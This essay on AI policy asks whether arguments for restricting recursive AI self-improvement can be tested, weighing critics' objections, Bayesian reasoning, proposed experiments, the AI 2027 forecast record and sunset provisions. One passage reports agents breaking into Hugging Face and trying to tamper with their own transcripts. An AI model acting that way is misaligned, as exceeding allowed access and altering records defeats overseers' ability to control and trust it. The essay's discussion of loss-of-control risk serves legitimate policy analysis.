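A government can judge a restriction by how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe only if it has some way to learn about that chance. Critics sometimes say that supporters of early restriction have made learning about it impossible, because they would treat any evidence as a reason to restrict. According to these critics, supporters would say that the danger has begun if AI progress speeds up, and that the warning will come too late if it doesn't.

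This charge combines three complaints:

- The hypothesis of a runaway loop predicts nothing that anyone could check.
- Supporters treat missing warning signs as consistent with danger, so a quiet year never counts against them.
- No finding would ever persuade supporters to lift a restriction.

A supporter can be guilty of one without the others. For example, someone might publish precise forecasts but refuse to say what would end a ban.

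### Testing a theory and judging a policy

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, because a single black swan would refute it. "There is a black swan somewhere" is true, but no observation could refute it, because people could count any number of white swans and still have missed a black one.

No evidence could refute the premise that AI progress may accelerate sharply, because "may" is consistent with any outcome. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely and leave the definition to future work. So the complaint about testability is fair if a supporter says only that an explosion could happen. To make the claim testable, the supporter has to add a quantity, a condition and a deadline. For example, they could claim that if AI does all the research at a company,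 the pace of progress will at least double within a year without any more chips.

A policy doesn't have to meet the same standard as a theory. Scientists can leave a question open for decades, but a government that postpones a restriction has chosen to let the research continue. An engineer who closes a bridge after finding a crack doesn't have to prove it would have collapsed. But she needs a reason to think it might have, and she should be able to say which inspection result would let her reopen it.

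Some claims are also too dangerous to test directly. A direct test of whether a loss of control over AI is permanent would require losing control and waiting. Scientists who study nuclear winter have the same difficulty, so they test parts of the theory, such as how much soot large fires produce and how long it stays in the air. The equivalent for AI is to test each premise of the argument separately.

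### Critics who say the evidence is weak

Several of the best-known critics argue that the evidence for the hypothesis is poor, not that the hypothesis is untestable. The two objections are to some extent incompatible, because evidence can't count against an untestable claim.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions with too little support. One of his five reasons for doubt is diminishing returns to research, which he doesn't consider decisive because a defender can always assume faster growth to offset them. But he thinks such a strong claim needs a strong argument, and that the leading philosophical defences don't provide one.

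One of those defences comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used "recalcitrance" to mean the effort it takes to make a system more intelligent. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* explains that Bostrom thought past progress in hardware and software suggested machine intelligence had doubled every 18 months. If each doubling takes the same effort, the effort per unit of intelligence halves every time. Thorstad replies that over the past fifty years, enormous gains in hardware have brought much smaller gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising.

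The disagreement is partly about units, because there is no agreed way to tell when intelligence has doubled. The feedback model tracks software quality instead, which requires assuming that the effective research workforce grows in proportion to it. The claim Thorstad disputes is also stronger than the premise about acceleration, since a tenfold speedup lasting two years could overwhelm governments without producing anything orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

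The sceptical view can be hard to refute too. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out a version of it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies in their sense, and contrasted this view with the habit of treating AI as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they warned that readers who had accepted their thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a single strong model presumably isn't evidence against the thesis.

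Narayanan (2026) has since written, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. That condition is testable, but supporters of early restriction would answer that evidence of a discontinuity would arrive too late.

In September 2026 Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much research it hands to AI. He argued that delegating tasks is not the same as automating them, that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress, and that faster progress is not an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need people and release software only moderately faster. He expects something similar in research. People can give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but they will still do the work between tasks,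 which is essential and hard to formalise. He therefore predicts no sudden change even if AI performs every well-defined task.

This is a good prediction because it could be proven wrong. Narayanan would be wrong if a company automated nearly all its research tasks and its research then became several times faster. But he also argues that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, which makes the prediction harder to test. On that view, METR's estimate of a doubled pace doesn't refute him, and a flat benchmark trend wouldn't confirm his prediction.

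Despite his doubts about speed, he thinks the human bottleneck is essential to staying in control and that a fully closed loop could remove it. He calls such a loop arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. So someone can doubt that an explosion is coming and still support regulating complete recursive self-improvement.

### Experiments that intelligence can't hurry

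Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, argues that physical experiments take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long.

Let h be how often an agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random, and let f be the fraction of hypotheses that would lead anywhere. The chance that its next choice is productive is

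h + (1 − h)f

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with h at 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with h at 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time. The better agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds 9 times (0.9 ÷ 0.1). In Luuk's simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. When each test took 100 units of time, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units to finish, compared with 9.4 when each test took one unit.

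The ceiling of 9 depends on which weaker agent Luuk chose for the comparison. The ceiling is 100 against an agent with h at 0.009, and the simulated advantage was 55. Luuk also treats the length of a test as fixed, but better AI researchers might find ways to learn from shorter training runs.

He accepts that purely digital fields are an exception, and most AI research is digital. His argument therefore applies more to what a very capable AI system could do in the physical world than to how fast the research loop could run. If an AI system needed new physical technology before it could escape human control, slow experiments would lengthen D, the time between the first sign and the point of no return.

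Luuk would rather restrict what AI systems can access than how intelligent they are. But he reasons that if progress were fast, nobody could contain a running system quickly enough, so containment would have to be in place beforehand. Supporters of early restrictions on research make the same argument about timing.

### What a ban would apply to

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that people can't ban something that doesn't exist. He says no test separates a superintelligent system from a current one, so a government trying to ban superintelligence would have to stop all advanced AI research. This is a serious problem for a ban defined by superintelligence, but less of one for a rule based on what a company permits its AI systems to do, which inspectors can check today.

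Kaplan accepts that AI systems could improve themselves step by step, but he expects the improvement to run out. A programmer might cut a browser's page-load time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but can't cut it below zero. Chan and colleagues agree that a limit exists and that r must eventually fall below 1, so the dispute is over where the limit lies. In their worked example, progress becomes ten times as fast after software has improved about 370-fold, so a limit would prevent that speedup only if it came before that point.

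He also cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as proof that AI has no goals of its own, since the system finished its assigned task and "dutifully reported its results". Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The sponsors of the proposed US ban cite the same incident as a warning, so critics as well as supporters can fit an event to what they already believe.

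The meaning of "self" causes a similar difficulty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what is supposed to be improving itself. Models have improved greatly at problems that software can mark right or wrong, but that doesn't mean they can replace human judgment about which problems are worth solving. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own speaker, which feeds back until the sound is only noise.

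Whether the claim can be tested depends on what counts as the "self" in recursive self-improvement. If it includes a company's staff, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years and nothing could refute the claim. If it means AI systems alone, no current system qualifies, and people can watch for the first one that does.

Salvaggio supports his doubts with a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the people who wrote those papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they responded poorly to feedback and stuck with approaches that were clearly failing. This is good evidence that people still contribute something important. Researchers could repeat the study each year with new papers, which would show whether the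 gap is closing.

### Company interests

Salvaggio treats the promise of an intelligence explosion as part of the AI boom. He published his article days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported similar suspicions in June. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that AI-written code showed the technology was helpful but not that it had made a great leap.

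A company's financial interest is a reason to check its statements, but it doesn't show that they are false. The redactions in METR's assessment make checking harder. Salvaggio describes METR's report as commissioned by Anthropic, though METR took no payment for it. Not all of Anthropic's incentives favour exaggeration. If the company had wanted only to create excitement, it would not have told the public in August that its speed-up was less than twofold when its private estimate was very close to two.

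### When a missing warning counts as evidence

The complaint about missing signs is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the loop is explosive, and evaluators are about to check whether research has sped up. The table shows how likely that person should think an explosive loop is after the check, depending on how much more likely a speed-up is if the loop is explosive than if it isn't.

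| Quality of the check | Chance of seeing a speed-up if explosive | Chance if mild | New belief if they see one | New belief if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Poor | 40% | 30% | 25% | 18% |
| Useless | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

When a test measures acceleration poorly, a supporter can reasonably say that finding no speed-up is weak evidence, but must then say the same about finding one. Nobody can consistently treat a result as strong evidence if it comes out one way and as no evidence if it comes out the other. A supporter who thinks METR's estimate greatly strengthens the case has to accept that a flat trend would have weakened it.

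The title of Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is the sceptic's question. Supporters should answer it by saying when they would expect to see an explosion and how surprised they would be if they hadn't seen one by then.

Salvaggio expects believers to dismiss the failed research test by pointing out that nobody says today's models can improve themselves. That reply is fair only if they also say which later model should pass, because otherwise they can repeat it after every failure.

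By the same arithmetic, a supporter might, without being dogmatic, keep a restriction after a check finds no speed-up. In the most favourable case considered earlier, restriction was worthwhile at any probability above 3.3%. After one good check with no speed-up, the probability is 7%, so restriction is still justified. After a second independent check with the same result, it falls to 2%. Restriction is then no longer justified, and a supporter who still defended it would deserve the complaint.

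### Experiments on the premises

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data. They propose several experiments that would test the premise about acceleration more directly.

One test is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and measure how much software progress they make. Suppose some teams get a tenth as much compute as others, and progress is proportional to research input. If compute accounts for two-thirds of that input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the teams with less compute should make only about 21% as much progress. If the supply of chips is fixed, an r of 1.39 would then shrink to about 0.46, and the loop would fade. If those teams instead made 80% as much progress, compute would account for only about a tenth of the input. The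 adjusted r would be about 1.25, and the loop could accelerate.

Such a trial would use human researchers, and AI researchers might be better or worse than humans at economising on compute. It would still be more informative than the current data on AI companies, from which Whitfill and Wu obtained two incompatible answers.

Another proposal is to test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with experiments that use little compute. Ho and Whitfill would also measure how much software progress has come from better data instead of better algorithms. Researchers could do this by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data, then comparing the four results. If better data produced most of the gains, a loop that ran only on new algorithms would be less likely to explode.

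Ho and Whitfill don't expect these experiments to settle the matter. Few organisations have enough compute to test a method at the largest scale, because doing so takes as much as training a leading model. The usual growth model might also be wrong for a research workforce that grows a thousandfold, because economists developed it for economies where inputs grow a few percent a year. One reader objected that it would be more useful to study the obstacles to automating real work, for example by asking whether models can learn from few examples or continue learning on the job. Governments could fund both kinds of study.

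The other premises are testable too. The table lists findings that would change the case for early restriction.

| Possible finding | Premise affected | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| r is clearly below 1 when compute is fixed | Sharp acceleration | Weakens it, though a large temporary speed-up could still happen |
| Teams with a tenth of the compute make nearly as much progress | Sharp acceleration | Strengthens it |
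| The pace multiple stays flat for a year while AI's share of research rises from a quarter to three-quarters | Sharp acceleration | Weakens it considerably |
| New models still take at least three months each, despite automated research | Sharp acceleration | Weakens it slightly, because progress comes in slower steps |
| Embedded auditors report a change in pace within weeks, and later data confirm it | Slow measurement | Weakens it |
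| A company discovers an acceleration six months after it began | Slow measurement | Strengthens it |
| Reviewers catch the same share of planted faults as AI does more of the research | Weakening oversight | Weakens it |
| A regulator halts selected research jobs within days in an unannounced drill | Slow response | Weakens it, if rivals abroad would stop too |
| A temporary restriction ends on schedule, and the companies recover their position | Restriction is reversible | Strengthens it |
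| A less careful rival takes a lasting lead during a restriction | Restriction is reversible | Weakens it |

If the pace of progress stayed flat for a year after full automation, that would be strong evidence against a fast feedback loop, the dangerous kind that leaves too little time for a trigger, but only weak evidence against a slow one. In the feedback model, progress should be running 2.7 times as fast after that year if λ − β is 0.39. If λ − β is 0.1, it should be only 1.2 times as fast, which current measurements couldn't distinguish from no change.

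However, waiting a year after full automation would mean running the self-improvement loop that supporters of early restrictions want to prevent. The same test during partial automation is safer but less conclusive, because the feedback is weaker and both sides would expect a mild result at first.

No row in the table tests whether a loss of control would be permanent. Researchers can study how well people contain escaped systems, but success with weak systems wouldn't prove much about strong ones. The complaint about testability is therefore largely correct for this half of the fifth premise. Supporters have to defend it by argument, and critics who are confident that people would regain control have to defend their view the same way.

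### How *AI 2027* has fared

Supporters can also make dated forecasts for others to score. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how automated research might lead to superintelligence. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but each thought it at least as likely to happen later.

The first grading was mixed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best score on a standard coding test rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the forecast of $18 billion. The group judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

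In April an outside analysis, *AI 2027 tracker*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. That is a good record on the predictions that could be judged, although some were easy. The forecasters admitted that one passage they got right was already true when they published it.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that by August real events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. They had wrongly expected the Chinese government to have consolidated the country's AI projects by then, and had greatly overestimated how prominent AI would become in one public survey.

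METR's November estimate put reality five months ahead of the scenario, which suggested that the forecasting model used by Lifland and colleagues had been wrong in the other direction. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7-fold or more by November less than a 4% chance. If a rival model had given that result a 20% chance, the evidence would favour the rival by at least five to one.

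These scores have weaknesses. The forecasters did most of the grading, and their February figure of 65% would have been 75% or 84% if they had averaged the results differently. The November figure depends on METR's uncertain estimate. If the overall speed-up was 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold, which wouldn't support the claim that reality is ahead of the forecast.

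The group has revised its forecasts in response to evidence, moving its expected dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Its record can't yet show whether it is right about an explosion, because most of its predictions about that concern 2027 and later. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast. So far the predictions in *AI 2027* have done well on direction and less consistently on speed, and the argument for early restriction depends mainly on speed.

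Two more forecasts can be checked soon. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Chan and colleagues cite a tentative extrapolation in which AI can complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. If neither result looked close at the end of 2028, supporters would need to lower their estimates and not just move the dates.

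The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so nobody could score them fairly if a government imposed a restriction. Supporters and critics would then disagree about whether the restriction had prevented an explosion or whether none had been coming.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

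Critics see the same trick in arguments about AI catastrophe. In the decision rule from the previous section, if the possible loss is 100, a restriction that costs 2 is worthwhile once the probability reaches 3.3%. If a supporter counts all the people who might ever live and sets the loss at a trillion, the required probability falls to about one in 300 billion. No experiment can show that a danger is less likely than that, so no realistic evidence could change the conclusion. Someone who initially put the chance of an explosive loop at 20% would need about 20 independent good checks, with no speed-up in any of them, before giving up the restriction.

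The reasoning also supports the opposite policy. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of a trillion, a restriction that raised its chance by even one in 500 billion would do more expected harm than all the restriction's ordinary drawbacks. A critic could easily imagine such an effect, perhaps through a reckless rival, but nobody could measure it. The decision would therefore depend on guesses about probabilities too small to check.

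Most supporters don't need to argue that even a tiny risk justifies restrictions, because the probabilities they defend are several percent or more. A government can avoid that argument by counting only people alive today and using only probabilities that informed people defend. The charge that no evidence could refute the claim does apply to supporters who start with a substantial probability and, when evidence lowers it, say that even one in a million would be enough.

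### Restrictions that evidence could end

Biology offers an example of a precaution that was revised in response to evidence. In 1974 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict safety rules in 1976. Within three years it began to relax them, as experience and tests of the risks suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared.

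AI self-improvement is harder to handle this way, because laboratories abroad might not accept the rules and a contained test might not stay contained. But a legislature could still write a restriction so that evidence can end it. It would need three provisions:

1. An expiry date, so that supporters have to make their case again with new evidence. The date should fall after the results of planned tests are due, because otherwise legislators would have to vote with no more information than before.
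2. Stated conditions for lifting the limit early. For example, it could end if independent trials put r below 1 at fixed compute with 90% confidence, and if reviewers went on catching planted faults at the same rate through two generations of models.
3. Money and compute for the tests. Without them, supporters could keep a restriction going simply by never collecting the evidence that might end it. Companies would probably have to contribute compute, since few other organisations have enough.

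The conditions must be ones researchers can meet while the restriction is in force. A law that banned the fully automated loop until someone showed that the loop was safe to run would never end. Exemptions for small experiments on isolated networks would help, as would conditions that depend on the separate premises. Luuk treats an empirical claim as acceptable only relative to an agreed test, tolerance and level of confidence. Critics and supporters could agree on all three before they saw any results.

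The law should also say what happens if the results are unclear, as they likely will be. It could renew the limit once for a shorter period and then require a fresh vote. The conditions should also allow for a tighter limit if the tests show that the loop is more dangerous than expected.

Current proposals mostly lack these provisions. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end once officials had their rules ready, whether or not anyone had learned more about the danger. The Future of Life Institute's demand includes a condition but no test for whether it has been met. Khanna's temporary ban comes closer, because it would end without a new vote.

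Only the complaint that no finding would lift the restriction still holds, and it is mainly about how people have written their proposals. Most supporters could answer it by adding a date and a list of tests. Hunt and Yampolskiy could not, because no laboratory result could refute their view that nobody can ever control self-improving AI.
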